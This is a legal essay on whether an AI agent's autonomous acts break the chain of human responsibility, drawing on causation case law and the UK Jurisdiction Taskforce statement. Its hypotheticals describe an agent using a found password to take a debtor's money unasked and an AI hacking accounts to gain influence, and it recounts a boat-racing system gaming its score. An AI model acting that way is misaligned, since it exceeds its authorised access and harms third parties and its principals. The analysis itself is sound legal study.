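# How much autonomy breaks the chain of human responsibility for an AI agent's acts

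## What is the chain of responsibility, and what does autonomy add to it?

An AI agent is software that receives a goal and takes actions towards it, such as sending messages, running code or moving money. Most current agents are built around a language model. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) describes how developers equip the model with a method for breaking a large task into smaller ones, a memory, and access to outside tools such as search engines, company data and payment systems. If someone asks such an agent to arrange a holiday, the agent itself may choose the flights and hotel and pay for them with that person's money.

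When an AI agent does harm that nobody ordered, the injured person will look for someone to pay, and in a serious case a prosecutor may look for someone to charge. Courts in England and the United States usually decide who is responsible by working backwards from the harm through the events that led to it, which lawyers call the chain of causation. Judges have long had to decide when a later event, such as a theft or a storm, ends the responsibility of the person whose carelessness came first. An AI agent adds an unfamiliar kind of event to the chain, a choice that no human made.

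### Factual cause and legal cause

Under the "but for" test, a person's conduct is a factual cause of harm if the harm would not have happened without it. According to *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, a civil claimant typically has to prove causation on the balance of probabilities, and a prosecutor has to prove it beyond reasonable doubt.

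The but-for test counts many acts as causes. Suppose a decorator working alone in a client's house goes out and leaves the front door unlocked, and a thief walks in and takes the jewellery. The jewellery would still be there if the decorator had locked the door. It would also still be there if the client hadn't wanted the hall painted, or if a neighbour hadn't recommended the decorator, yet nobody would make the neighbour pay for the loss.

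Legal cause is narrower, covering only the factual causes that a court treats as close enough to the harm to justify liability. CLIC's *Legal causation*, a public guide to the law of Hong Kong, which shares the English common law tradition, describes the decision as an evaluative judgment involving both common sense and policy. In the guide's example, a decorator who failed to lock up is liable for a theft. Only the thief acted deliberately, but the whole purpose of the decorator's duty to lock up was to keep thieves out.

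The thief's entry is an intervening act, which is a later act by someone or something other than the defendant that contributes to the harm. Some intervening acts break the chain, meaning they end the earlier person's liability. English lawyers call such an act a *novus actus interveniens*, and American lawyers call it a superseding cause.

Harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the defendant's place would have expected harm of that kind. Even a very small risk can count, and the Law Commission notes that no one needs to have foreseen the exact mechanism. An intervening act that a reasonable person would have expected seldom breaks the chain.

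Remoteness is the rule that a defendant is not liable for harm of a kind too far removed from what was foreseeable. If the thief sells the jewellery, buys a car with the proceeds and runs over a cyclist, the decorator's open door is a factual cause of the injury, but the decorator is not liable for it. American courts use the doctrine of proximate cause for much the same purpose. One test, from a Connecticut decision cited in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026), is whether the injury was "of the same general nature as the foreseeable risk".

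### Who stands behind an agent

Any AI agent has a developer, who builds the model or the application, a deployer, who puts it into service, and a user, who gives it the task. One company may fill more than one of these roles. The word "principal" is useful for whoever sets the agent to work, though using it here doesn't imply that the law of agency applies.

Supply chains are often longer than that. The Law Commission counts seven steps, from collecting training data to monitoring the system after release, and a different company in a different country may carry out each one. In its example, a healthcare provider orders a medical diagnosis system from a contractor. The contractor takes a general model from its developer and trains it further for diagnosis, a specialist supplier helps prepare the data, and another firm writes the surrounding software. A patient harmed by the system therefore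 faces five possible defendants, with control divided among them. The provider can switch the system off at any time but may have had little say in its design, while the data supplier may have had a large influence on the diagnosis without ever meeting the patient.

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group that publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, considers a similar set of participants. Its Legal Statement of July 2026, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, covers unintended harm. In the summary *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, Whittaker, a member of the expert group that supported the drafters, lists the participants as data providers, developers of general models, developers of applications, hosting suppliers, users and affected third parties. Kolt uses an older name, the "many hands problem", for the difficulty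 of assigning responsibility when several people each contribute something and each can blame the others.

They can also point to the agent, but an AI system has no legal personality, the status that allows humans and companies to hold rights, owe duties and appear in court as a party. The Law Commission concludes that in England and Wales nobody can sue or prosecute an AI system, so someone has to find a human or a company to hold accountable for it. American law is similar. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential 2006 summary of the law, classes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". Kolt, who quotes the passage, points out that it begins with "at present", which leaves room for a different rule as technology changes. The Law Commission raises legal personality for AI as a "potentially radical" option but doubts that current systems are advanced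 enough to warrant it. It is also unclear, as Kolt observes, how a financial penalty or social disapproval would work in practice against a piece of software.

If the agent cannot be held liable for the harm and no human or company is liable either, lawyers call this a liability gap. The Law Commission expects such gaps to be more likely with highly autonomous systems, which are harder to predict and control. It adds that a gap is not necessarily a defect, because nobody is liable for plenty of the harm that humans do. Kolt, however, worries that designers and operators could use the agent's autonomy as an excuse, and that a rule tying liability to control would reward them for giving up control.

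### Autonomy as a matter of degree

The Law Commission considers an AI system autonomous to the extent that it can achieve its objectives with little or no human direction or supervision. That definition covers everything from a mail filter to an agent that runs a business. A more useful way to divide cases is by who sets the goal and who chooses the means. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) uses this division in experiments on how people assign causes, with three stories about hacked bank accounts. With low autonomy, the user sets both the goal and the means by telling the AI to make money by hacking bank accounts. With medium autonomy, the user asks only for money, and the AI chooses hacking as the means. With high autonomy, the AI sets both. After interacting with the user, it infers that wealth would increase its influence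 in society, and it hacks the accounts for that reason.

The middle category is wide. In *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), a framework for supply-chain management, the human owns the goal at all five levels, and the levels differ in who turns it into action. At the lowest level the agent only executes. Higher up it forms the tasks, then breaks the goal into parts, and at the two highest levels it interprets the goal. Interpretation matters a good deal in practice because an instruction such as "Recover the overdue invoices" could mean sending polite reminders, offering a discount for prompt payment or threatening to sue. An agent that interprets the instruction itself makes a choice the human left open.

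In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) set out five levels of autonomy, which Abungu numbers from 0 to 4. The levels measure how much of a program's operation the model controls. The paper avoids the word "agency" because philosophers usually tie it to beliefs, desires and acting for reasons, and AI systems are not known to have mental states of that kind.

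| Level | Name | What the model controls | What the human controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Simple processor | Nothing in the program's flow; it only produces output | Everything |
| 1 | Router | When the program takes one fixed path or another | How each function works |
| 2 | Tool call | How a function runs: which tool, with what inputs | What functions the program carries out |
| 3 | Multi-step agent | Which functions to run, when and how, and whether to continue | What functions exist |
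| 4 | Fully autonomous agent | The writing and running of new code | Nothing |

Most commercial agents are at level 3. Abungu places OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent there, along with the teams of agents in Anthropic's Claude Code, and in April 2026 knew of no public agent at level 4. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey published that September, also reports that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, though it relies on a source from 2025. The boundary of the top level is less clear than the table suggests. Coding agents routinely write and run new code, but they fall below that level because the fuller definition from Mitchell and colleagues requires code "beyond predefined constraints".

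A lawyer can also learn more from their scale about an agent's means than about its goals. The sample program for level 4 still starts from a user's request, but Abungu takes the top level to mean an agent that decides what to do without human prompting. The philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig goes further and reserves "fully autonomous" for an agent that can change its own goals, according to *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, a commentary on his work.

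*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) defines an agent as autonomous when nobody retains authority over what it pursues, regardless of where its goals came from. A self-driving car is delegated rather than autonomous if its owner sets the destination and can override the trip. An agent with human-written goals is still autonomous if the human who wrote them kept no power over their pursuit. The test is attractive for a court because it is easier to prove whether somebody kept the power to stop an agent than how a goal formed inside a model.

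Whichever scale is used, someone usually chose the agent's level of autonomy. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role, which can be operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer, somewhat like the car industry's levels of driving automation. It treats the level as a design decision, separate from the agent's capability. A developer can require a very capable agent to ask before every payment, or let a less capable one spend without asking. The autonomy that seems to separate the human from the harm is therefore partly the result of a human decision.

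The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce uses "autonomous" in yet another way. Its Legal Statement defines AI as "a technology that is autonomous", and A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, a law firm's commentary, lists three features that go with this definition: an unpredictable relationship between inputs and outputs, opaque reasoning, and limited user control over outputs. None of these concerns who set the goal. A chatbot that invents a court case in reply to a simple question can have all three without pursuing any aim of its own. Bristows' *Can AI be sued?* adds that the Taskforce considered focusing on adaptability instead, but decided that any legal issue adaptability raised would already arise from autonomy.

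Each of the marks complicates a particular legal test. Unpredictable output makes it harder to show that the harm was foreseeable. Opaque reasoning complicates factual cause, because if nobody knows why a system acted as it did, a claimant will struggle to prove that more careful conduct by the defendant would have prevented the harm. Limited control raises the question of whether the user was at fault at all. The Taskforce nevertheless concluded that English law can largely cope without a special regime, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026).

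### The overdue invoices

Suppose a small firm subscribes to an AI agent, which a software company has built on another company's language model. The firm gives the agent access to its email and a web browser and tells it to collect payment on overdue invoices. The agent finds the password to a debtor's online account in an old email, logs in, and transfers the amount owed to the firm. Nobody at the firm asked for this or knew about it. Even if the debt was due, the firm had no right to collect it that way.

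The firm is both the deployer and the user, which makes it the principal. The two companies behind the software are developers. Factual cause is fairly easy to show, at least against the firm, because the money would have stayed where it was if the firm had not set the agent to work. Legal cause is harder to show, and how hard depends on what the firm told the agent to do.

In another version of the case, an employee acting for the firm instructs the agent to find the password, enter the account and take the money, and the agent complies. The human has set both the goal and the means. The firm would plainly be responsible if the employee had done all this personally, so does it matter that software carried out the order?

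In the original facts, the firm set only the goal. The agent itself chose to use the password, from many possible means, most of them lawful. Does that choice count as an intervening act that breaks the chain, or should a reasonable firm expect such a choice when it gives an agent an open instruction and free access to its old email?

Finally, suppose the firm never mentioned debts. It told the agent to file correspondence and keep the ledger up to date, but the agent found the unpaid sums, formed the goal of collecting them, and took the money. The firm gave the agent access and switched it on. Is that enough to make the firm responsible for a project it never assigned? If not, is a developer responsible, or is nobody?

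## When does the act of another person, a child or an animal break the chain?

The leading cases go back to 1773 and concern intervening acts by frightened stallholders, bolting horses, small children, escaped young offenders, squatters and a heroin user. Courts are generally readier to find the chain broken when the later actor chose freely and understood the situation well. There are important exceptions. In several civil cases, a responsible adult did the harm on purpose and the careless defendant still had to pay.

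### Reflexes and animals

In 1770 Shepherd threw a lighted squib, a kind of firework, into a crowded market house in Somerset. It landed on a gingerbread stall. A man called Willis grabbed it and threw it across the building, where it landed on the stall of a trader called Ryal, who threw it again. It hit Scott in the face, exploded and blinded him in one eye. In *Scott v Shepherd* (1773) most of the judges held Shepherd liable. Chief Justice de Grey reasoned that Willis and Ryal were not free agents because they were trying to save themselves from immediate danger.

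Justice Blackstone disagreed because he thought both men had used their own judgment and could have got rid of the squib more carefully. Strictly, the judges were arguing about whether Scott had brought the right type of lawsuit, since the type he chose covered only direct injuries, but lawyers still read the case for its disagreement about free agency. De Grey's view has lasted better. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht Co Ltd* (1970), a House of Lords decision about escaped young offenders, Lord Reid said that human action complicates the chain of causation, but made an exception for "an instinctive reaction".

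In *Haynes v Harwood* (1935), a boy, some horses and a police constable all contributed to an accident after a driver left a horse-drawn van unattended in a crowded street. The boy threw a stone at the horses, which bolted towards a woman and some children. The constable ran out and stopped them, but was injured and sued the van's owners. The owners argued that he had taken the risk voluntarily, according to a 1934 report of the trial in Papers Past, a New Zealand newspaper archive. The judge found the owners negligent, partly because the chain that should have held the van's wheels was not in place.

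The Court of Appeal also decided for the constable. Lord Justice Greer thought it enough that the accident was of a class that "might well be anticipated", even if this particular accident was improbable. The horses reacted to a stone. The boy acted on purpose, but such mischief is one of the reasons for not leaving horses alone in a street full of children. The constable made the most deliberate choice of the three, though in an emergency and under a general duty to protect life. According to a summary by Alexi, a legal research service, the court held that the owners should have foreseen that somebody would try to stop the horses.

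In *Causation in (Criminal) Law*, Simester (2017) argues that an animal's behaviour can be part of the causal chain the first person started, because an animal that cannot reflect on its reasons may respond to a stimulus almost mechanically, as Pavlov's dogs did. A mature adult's decision, by contrast, has so many influences that a single defendant's contribution is usually lost among them.

An animal can still break the chain by doing something extraordinary. In a 1986 New Zealand case, a man knocked a woman unconscious on a beach and left her below the high-water mark. The tide drowned her, and the court held that he had caused her death. Simester changes the facts so that the man leaves her above the mark and a stray dog drags her down the beach. The dog has no more understanding than the tide, but we might no longer hold the man responsible for the drowning.

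### Children

Adults are supposed to expect children to make bad choices. The Spectator (1949) recounts an 1841 English case in which a seven-year-old boy climbed on a horse and cart that a driver had left in the street. The court held that the driver should have expected this, and the Chief Justice thought him more at fault for tempting the boy than the boy was for giving in.

The article's main subject was *Yachuk v Oliver Blais Co Ltd* (1949), a Canadian case that was appealed to the Privy Council in London. Two boys aged nine and seven had seen a film with burning torches in it and wanted some of their own. One garage refused to sell them petrol. At a second, they said that their mother's car had stopped down the street, and asked for five cents' worth in a lard pail. The attendant was suspicious and asked whether it was really for dry cleaning, but he believed the story and sold them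 about a pint. They soaked a bulrush in it and struck a match, and the pail caught fire as well.

In *Yachuk v Oliver Blais Co Ltd*, a nine-year-old boy lied to buy petrol from a garage company and was burned in a fire he helped start. The trial judge thought these facts counted heavily against him, since he was bright and his father had warned him about petrol. The higher courts saw his conduct as the ordinary mischief of a normal boy, and the Privy Council held the company liable. According to the case summary, a supplier can owe a duty to someone who cannot appreciate the risks of his own act. The judges added that the question would have been "more debatable" if the boy had known more about petrol than children his age usually do.

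That caution suggests that the child's understanding is the decisive fact, and a later American decision supports this reading. In *Tharp v Monsees* (1959), the Missouri Supreme Court declined to hold a service station liable after it sold petrol in a jar to a twelve-year-old, reasoning that the dangers of petrol are common knowledge, even among the young. This child was only three years older than the boy in *Yachuk*, and the seller had asked no questions.

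In *Carmarthenshire County Council v Lewis* (1955) the child was about four and understood almost nothing of the danger. While his teacher was dealing with an emergency, he wandered out of his school through a gate that was open or very easy to open. A lorry driver swerved to avoid him, hit a telegraph pole and died. The House of Lords held the council liable for failing to make the gate secure, but did not blame the teacher. Lord Reid thought that a child left alone might well get out, that a traffic accident was then "far from improbable", and that the council could easily have prevented it. *When Pedestrians Must Pay*, an article published that year in the trade magazine *Commercial Motor*, observed that one could hardly talk of "negligence" in a child of that age.

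Even so, a child's behaviour can go beyond what an adult has to answer for. Simester cites an 1827 prosecution in which a father offered his child a sip of an alcoholic drink. The child unexpectedly seized it, drank it all and died. The court said the father had not caused the death.

### People in the defendant's charge

The intervening actors in *Dorset Yacht* were old enough to know what they were doing. They were trainees from a Borstal, a custodial institution for young offenders. In September 1962 three officers took a party of them to Brownsea Island in Poole Harbour. The officers had instructions to keep the trainees under control but went to bed. During the night seven trainees took a yacht and collided with another, which they boarded and damaged further. All seven had criminal records, and five had escaped from a Borstal before.

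The owners of the damaged yacht sued the Home Office, which employed the officers. The Home Office argued that nobody can be liable for a wrong done by a person of full age and capacity who is neither their servant nor acting on their behalf. Lord Reid answered that the owners were complaining about the officers' own carelessness, and that the trainees' crimes were merely how that carelessness led to damage. He found that the trainees' acts did not break the chain. The House of Lords decided a preliminary issue on assumed facts, so it did not establish what the officers had done.

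Lord Reid also thought that an intervening human act breaks the chain unless it was "something very likely to happen". In his view, foreseeability was too weak a test, because anyone who buys a lottery ticket can foresee winning, but nobody would call a win the natural and probable result of buying one. If the act was likely, it made no difference whether it was innocent or criminal. A court might find a break more easily if the actor was an adult rather than a child, but he saw no other distinction between them.

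One of Lord Reid's authorities was a Scottish case of 1889. A promoter had advertised a balloon descent, and when the balloon landed in a farmer's field, a crowd rushed in after it and destroyed the crops. The court let the claim against the promoter proceed, although the spectators could all have stayed on the road, because a crowd was just what his advertisement would produce. In *Causation, Care and Criminals*, Weinrib found it startling that Lord Reid had replaced foreseeability with likelihood, and complained that he relied on only two of the many cases on intervening acts.

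The Court of Appeal had to decide whether to follow Lord Reid in *Lamb v Camden LBC* (1981). In 1973 workers replacing a sewer for Camden council broke a water main outside Mrs Lamb's house. The water washed away soil under the foundations, the walls cracked, and the tenant left. Squatters got into the empty house in 1974. After they left, Mrs Lamb's father and neighbours had some windows boarded up, but a second group broke in the next year, stripped out the central heating and burned the panelling for fuel. The council accepted liability for the original damage, which cost over £50,000 to repair, but disputed the claim for nearly £30,000 for what the squatters had done.

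All three judges refused to make the council pay, but they disagreed on why. Lord Denning rejected Lord Reid's test. He did not believe the Home Office should pay for every theft by a prisoner who escapes through a guard's carelessness, steals a car, drives for miles and burgles one house after another, even though each theft may be very likely. He thought judges used duty, causation and remoteness to limit liability as a matter of policy. He said it was Mrs Lamb's job to keep squatters out, since the council did not occupy the house and had no right to enter it, and that she could have insured against theft and malicious damage.

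Lord Justice Oliver found Lord Reid's test workable, but possibly too generous to claimants. He suggested that a court might sometimes require a probability "amounting almost to inevitability" before holding a defendant responsible for the act of a third party he does not control. Lord Justice Watkins thought the squatters' damage was reasonably foreseeable but still too remote. He would look at the nature of the act, when and where it happened, who did it and what they intended, and in the end he relied on an "instinctive feeling". The three judgments are so different that a usable rule is difficult to extract from them.

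The squatters in the Camden case and the trainees in *Dorset Yacht* all acted deliberately and unlawfully, but only the trainees were in the defendant's custody. The officers in charge of the trainees had the power, and orders, to stop them. Camden council had no authority over the squatters and no key to the house.

### Adults who know what they are doing

The clearest example of an act that breaks the chain comes from criminal law. In 1996 Marco Bosque asked Kennedy for something to help him sleep. Kennedy prepared a dose of heroin and handed him the syringe, and Bosque injected himself and died soon afterwards. A jury convicted Kennedy of manslaughter, but the House of Lords quashed the conviction in *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007). *Causing trouble* (2007), a post on a New Zealand criminal law blog, reproduces the main passages of the judgment. Bosque "had a choice", and he injected himself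 "knowing what he was doing".

The Law Lords drew on *Causation in the Law* by the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. Under its principle, "the free, deliberate, and informed intervention of a second person" who means to exploit a situation created by the first normally relieves the first person of criminal responsibility, unless the two are acting together. The judgment also quotes Glanville Williams, who contrasted persuading somebody with boiling a kettle. Putting a kettle on the stove causes the water to boil, but urging a friend to act, or even offering money, may make the act much more probable without causing it in that sense.

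The principle's limits follow from its wording. The Law Lords mentioned the young, the vulnerable and people not fully responsible for their actions, and cases of duress, necessity, deception and mistake. In each case, the person's choice is either not free or not informed. If Kennedy had told Bosque that the syringe contained a harmless sedative, Bosque would still have pressed the plunger, but he would not have made an informed choice to inject heroin.

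A second limit applies when people act together. The House of Lords had held that a supplier is never guilty of manslaughter when a fully informed and responsible adult freely injects the drug and dies. In *R v Burgess* (2008), the Court of Appeal considered the case of a man called Byram, who had done more than supply the drug. He drew the heroin into the syringe, found a vein in his friend's arm and laid the needle against the skin, and by his account the friend pressed the plunger. The court thought a jury could have found that the two men administered the dose jointly. It quashed his conviction only because he had pleaded guilty on a mistaken view of the law.

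The line can be hard to draw. In *R v Rogers* (2003), the defendant held a belt tight around a man's arm as a tourniquet while the man injected himself. The Court of Appeal upheld a manslaughter conviction, but the House of Lords later said in *Kennedy* that the court had been wrong to do so.

Some other common law courts give free choice less weight. In 2009 Scotland's High Court of Justiciary held that a user's decision to take a drug does not always break the chain. Simester complains that Canadian law has "lost sight" of the principle, citing a 2012 Supreme Court decision about a man who died after two brothers beat him unconscious in a bar and a bouncer then hit him.

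### A free choice against a duty to guard

The rival approach starts with why the defendant's conduct was wrong. If the defendant had a duty to guard against a certain act, that act cannot break the chain, however freely someone chose it. In *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), the case behind the example of the decorator and the unlocked door, the thief's choice was free, deliberate and informed, but the decorator still had to pay.

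The Restatement (Second) of Torts, published in 1965 by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, academics and practitioners, sets out this approach in detail for American law. Section 442 lists considerations for deciding whether an intervening force is a superseding cause. They include whether the force caused a different kind of harm from the one the defendant's negligence would otherwise have caused, and whether it looks extraordinary in hindsight. Several of the following sections keep the defendant liable for normal responses to danger, such as panic or an attempted rescue.

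Sections 448 and 449 deal with deliberate wrongs. Under section 448, a crime is a superseding cause even if the defendant's negligence created the opportunity for it, unless the defendant should have realised that somebody might take that opportunity. Under section 449, if the likelihood of the act is one of the hazards that made the defendant negligent, the act does not relieve the defendant of liability, even if it is criminal. Section 34 of the Restatement (Third), published in 2010, replaces most of this with a single rule. When an independent act is also a factual cause, the defendant is liable only for harms that result from the risks that made the defendant's conduct wrongful.

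*Reeves v Commissioner of Police* (1999) is a harder example than the decorator. The police knew that a prisoner was a suicide risk, but they left the hatch in his cell door open and he used it to hang himself. A doctor had found no sign of mental illness, so the court treated him as being of sound mind and making his own decision. The House of Lords held the police liable because the purpose of their duty was to prevent his suicide, but halved the damages to reflect his part in the death.

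The table applies both approaches to the cases. The second and third columns show what each would lead one to expect.

| Case and intervening actor | Free, deliberate and informed act ends liability | Duty to guard against the act preserves liability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Scott*: men in danger | Chain holds | Chain holds | Liable |
| *Haynes*: boy, horses, rescuer | Chain holds | Chain holds | Liable |
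| *Yachuk*: boy of nine | Chain holds | Chain holds | Liable |
| *Lewis*: child of about four | Chain holds | Chain holds | Liable |
| *Dorset Yacht*: escaped trainees | Chain probably breaks | Chain holds | Chain held, on assumed facts |
| *Stansbie*: thief | Chain breaks | Chain holds | Liable |
| *Reeves*: prisoner of sound mind | Chain breaks | Chain holds | Liable for half |
| *Lamb*: squatters | Chain breaks | Chain breaks | Not liable for squatters' damage |
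| *Kennedy*: heroin user | Chain breaks | Chain probably holds | Not guilty |

The two approaches give the same answers for reflexes, animals and young children. They differ when a competent adult, or something close to one, does what the defendant should have prevented. The duty approach fits the results of those civil cases better, but it does not fit *Kennedy*, since one obvious reason for banning the supply of heroin is that people will inject it. Hart and Honoré knew about cases like *Stansbie* and, according to Simester, classed that kind of liability as only "quasi causal". In their view, the decorator did not cause the theft but had to pay for providing the opportunity.

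Simester explains the split by arguing that a conviction is personal in a way that an order to pay damages is not. A conviction labels someone a criminal, and nobody should be able to put that label on another person by freely choosing to commit a crime. He calls this the principle of personal control. In a civil case, an innocent claimant has already suffered a loss, and somebody must bear it. The argument is persuasive about crime, but it doesn't explain why civil courts once gave free choice more weight than they do now. In 1910, for example, a court held that a railway company whose gasoline had spilled through a Kentucky town would escape liability if the man who set it alight had done so deliberately.

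The duty approach is also difficult to apply, because a judge must first decide what the duty was for. Lord Justice Oliver asked whether Camden's workmen had a duty not to break a water pipe "so as to cause" squatters to invade a house a year later. Put that way, the claim sounds absurd. A lawyer for Mrs Lamb could have argued instead that the council had a duty not to make houses uninhabitable, and that people break into empty houses. CLIC lists the duty to protect against the act as only one of three things courts consider when a third party intervenes, along with how unreasonable the act was and whether the defendant could have expected it.

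Likelihood matters less than Lord Reid's test suggests. A burglary during the decorator's two-hour absence was improbable, as Lord Denning pointed out, yet the decorator was liable. Bosque had asked for heroin and was holding a full syringe, so his injection was close to certain, but it still broke the chain. Lord Reid had held in *McKew* (1969) that a man with a weakened leg could not recover for a second injury after he took an unreasonable risk, even if others could have foreseen that he would probably take one. A high probability helps a claimant who can also show that the defendant had control over the actor, as in *Dorset Yacht*, or that the actor lacked understanding, as in *Lewis*. It may not be enough when the actor is a stranger with a free choice.

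A court cannot always sort actors into free and unfree. Simester observes that no person is perfectly autonomous, and that most adults hold values they did not really choose. A threat may dominate a victim's reasoning so much that the person who made it causes the response, even though the victim is thinking rationally. But the chain may break if the victim responds in an extraordinary way. English criminal courts will hold an attacker responsible for injuries that a victim suffers while running away, unless the attempt to escape was, in the word of one judgment, "daft".

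## Can a defendant say that the machine acted on its own?

When an AI agent chooses a harmful way of carrying out an instruction, the person who gave the instruction can argue that the agent's choice broke the chain of responsibility. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce mostly rejected this argument in its Legal Statement of July 2026, which has no legal force. California rejected it by statute. In both places, a defendant can still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did, which is a large exception.

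### The case for a break

Kowert made an early version of the argument in 2017, treating a system that learns as a possible superseding cause. It depends on the difference between software that follows written rules and software that has learned its behaviour. If a programmer writes a rule telling a payment system to empty an account, the programmer has chosen that result. A learning system instead picks up its behaviour from data or experience, and may do something that neither the developer nor the user had considered. The system makes the last decision before the harm, and the defendant can compare that decision to a thief's or a heroin user's.

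*AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill that became California's statute, gives an example from a boat-racing video game. Dario Amodei, now the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, was developing a system that taught itself to play. It learned to drive in circles in a harbour, hitting other boats and catching fire, because this scored more points than winning the race. No human chose that strategy, but humans did choose to reward points instead of victories, so the example also shows that a goal chosen by humans can lead a system to a surprising strategy.

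An agent's choice only partly resembles the human acts that break the chain, which must be free, deliberate and informed under the principle the House of Lords applied in *Kennedy*. An agent that compares several ways of collecting a debt and picks one acts deliberately, at least in the sense that it selects a means to an end. It may also be informed, since a language model can often explain why using another person's password is unlawful. It is much harder to call the agent free. Bosque injected heroin because he wanted it. An agent collecting debts is pursuing the firm's goal, using access the firm gave it and following instructions the firm can change. In that respect it is closer to the trainees in *Dorset Yacht*, who were in the officers' charge, than to the squatters in Mrs Lamb's house.

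The duty-based approach is even less favourable to the defendant. One reason to supervise an agent is that it may choose a bad way to reach its goal. If a firm was careless in leaving an agent unsupervised, the firm should have prevented the agent's bad choice by supervising it, just as the decorator should have prevented the theft by locking the door.

In a 2024 chapter, Morgan considered what would follow if an AI could be an intervening agent. When a thief's choice ends someone else's liability, the owner still has a claim against the thief, even if the thief is hard to find or has no money. An AI agent has no legal personality, so if its choice ended someone else's liability, the injured person would have nobody to sue unless another human or company in the supply chain was also at fault.

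### The Taskforce compares the agent to a child

No court has to follow the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's Legal Statement, even though the Taskforce's chair, Sir Geoffrey Vos, is Master of the Rolls, one of England's most senior judges. Lawyers quoted in Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* still expect it to be highly influential, because courts have decided few cases about harm from AI. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* points out that English judges have adopted the Taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts. According to the Law Gazette, Matthew Lavy, the barrister who led the drafting, said at the launch that the team had "deliberately avoided" giving an opinion on what the law should be. The Statement is therefore best read as a careful prediction of what English judges would do.

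The Taskforce's draft of January 2026 observed that English private law had never had to deal with autonomy in anything except humans. *AI & liability* (2026), a commentary on the draft by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, notes that an AI tool's autonomous actions could raise new questions about breaks in the chain. Judges usually sort intervening acts into natural events, such as storms and landslides, and the acts of other people. The draft acknowledged that the output of a general-purpose model does not fit neatly into either group, and the Association of Personal Injury Lawyers agreed in its response to the consultation, *Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026).

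The Taskforce compared an autonomous AI to a human child. *You could be liable for not using AI*, by the barrister Mandagere (2026), explains that children have limited autonomy and that courts do not usually treat their acts as breaking the chain of responsibility, even when a child acts deliberately and voluntarily. In *Yachuk*, the garage that sold petrol to the boys was liable even though they meant to make a torch with it. If the comparison is right, a defendant gains little by proving that an AI agent made a real choice, because children make real choices too.

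The comparison with a child is imperfect because an AI agent's problem is often not ignorance. The garage was liable because a nine-year-old did not understand petrol, and courts are less protective when the child knows more. An AI agent may be able to recite the law on unauthorised access and still log in to somebody else's account. If understanding were decisive, a firm would, strangely, be safer from liability with a very capable agent than with a crude one, because the capable agent would look more like an adult.

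Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) describes the Taskforce's discussion of two kinds of case, those where a third party misuses an AI system and those where the system acts autonomously. For misuse, the Taskforce used the example of a knife manufacturer. The manufacturer presumably knows that some people will use knives to commit crimes, but it is not generally liable when they do, because the criminal's independent decision is likely to break the chain. A developer or deployer is similarly unlikely to be liable when a bad actor misuses its AI, unless the AI was obviously dangerous and lacked suitable safeguards, or the developer or deployer could and should have prevented the misuse. The more general the AI's purpose, the more extreme the circumstances would have to be for the developer or deployer to be liable.

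According to Freshfields, an AI's autonomous acts resemble human decisions in substance, but there may be no other person whom the law can hold responsible. The Taskforce concluded that it is "highly likely" that a developer or deployer, or both, would be liable for harm caused by an AI acting autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". Much would depend on the AI's capabilities and limitations, its level of autonomy, and how much supervision it had or should have had.

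If a fraudster tells an agent to break into a stranger's bank account and it does, the developer can blame the fraudster, as a knife manufacturer can blame an attacker. If an honest user asks the agent to earn some money and it breaks into the account on its own initiative, the developer has no criminal to blame. The developer's position is much weaker in the second case, even though the agent may have run the same commands in both.

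A&O Shearman suggests that the knife comparison may be weaker than the Taskforce thinks, because misuse of an AI model could have far more serious and widespread consequences than misuse of a knife. The firm still expects successful claims against the developers of general-purpose models to be very rare, because English courts are reluctant to recognise a duty owed to an indefinite class of people.

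Pinsent Masons concludes from the Statement that the more an AI system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable for what it does in that mode. This is nearly the opposite of what a defendant who blames the machine would argue. The conclusion makes sense if liability depends on control, since someone who builds a system to run without supervision has taken on the job of making it safe to leave alone. It is less secure if liability depends on foreseeability. Mandagere reports the Taskforce's view that a general model's output will inevitably be unpredictable to some degree, so a court could find it unforeseeable or treat it as the result of a decision the developer did not make. A&O Shearman adds that the Taskforce conceded that the more autonomous the system, the harder a court may find it to hold the provider liable under existing tort law.

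### When the chain holds and nobody pays

The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers, which speaks for people who bring injury claims, worried that if a system learned a new principle of action after its release, a court might decide that this learning broke the chain between the developers' decisions and the eventual output. Injured people would then face what the association called a "justice gap". It asked the Taskforce to say that such cases would need an oversight mechanism.

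Lavy acknowledged at the launch that people had raised questions about "liability gaps" during the consultation, and he discussed two of them. One was the difficulty of proving causation, which he thought more theoretical than real because courts have resolved difficult cases before. He gave the example of mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, where a victim may have worked for several negligent employers and be unable to prove whose asbestos caused the disease. He conceded that there might not be "absolute certainty" until courts had decided cases.

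The other gap is harder to close because it doesn't depend on a break in the chain. Suppose a firm tests an agent properly, limits its access and supervises it sensibly, and the agent does harm anyway. The firm caused the harm but was not negligent. English law has a form of strict liability (liability without fault) for defective products, but Lavy noted that it does not apply to pure software. Unless a contract or some other duty applies, the injured person bears the loss. Mandagere notes that a negligence claim may also fail if a reasonable programmer would have found it hard to predict how the system would go wrong.

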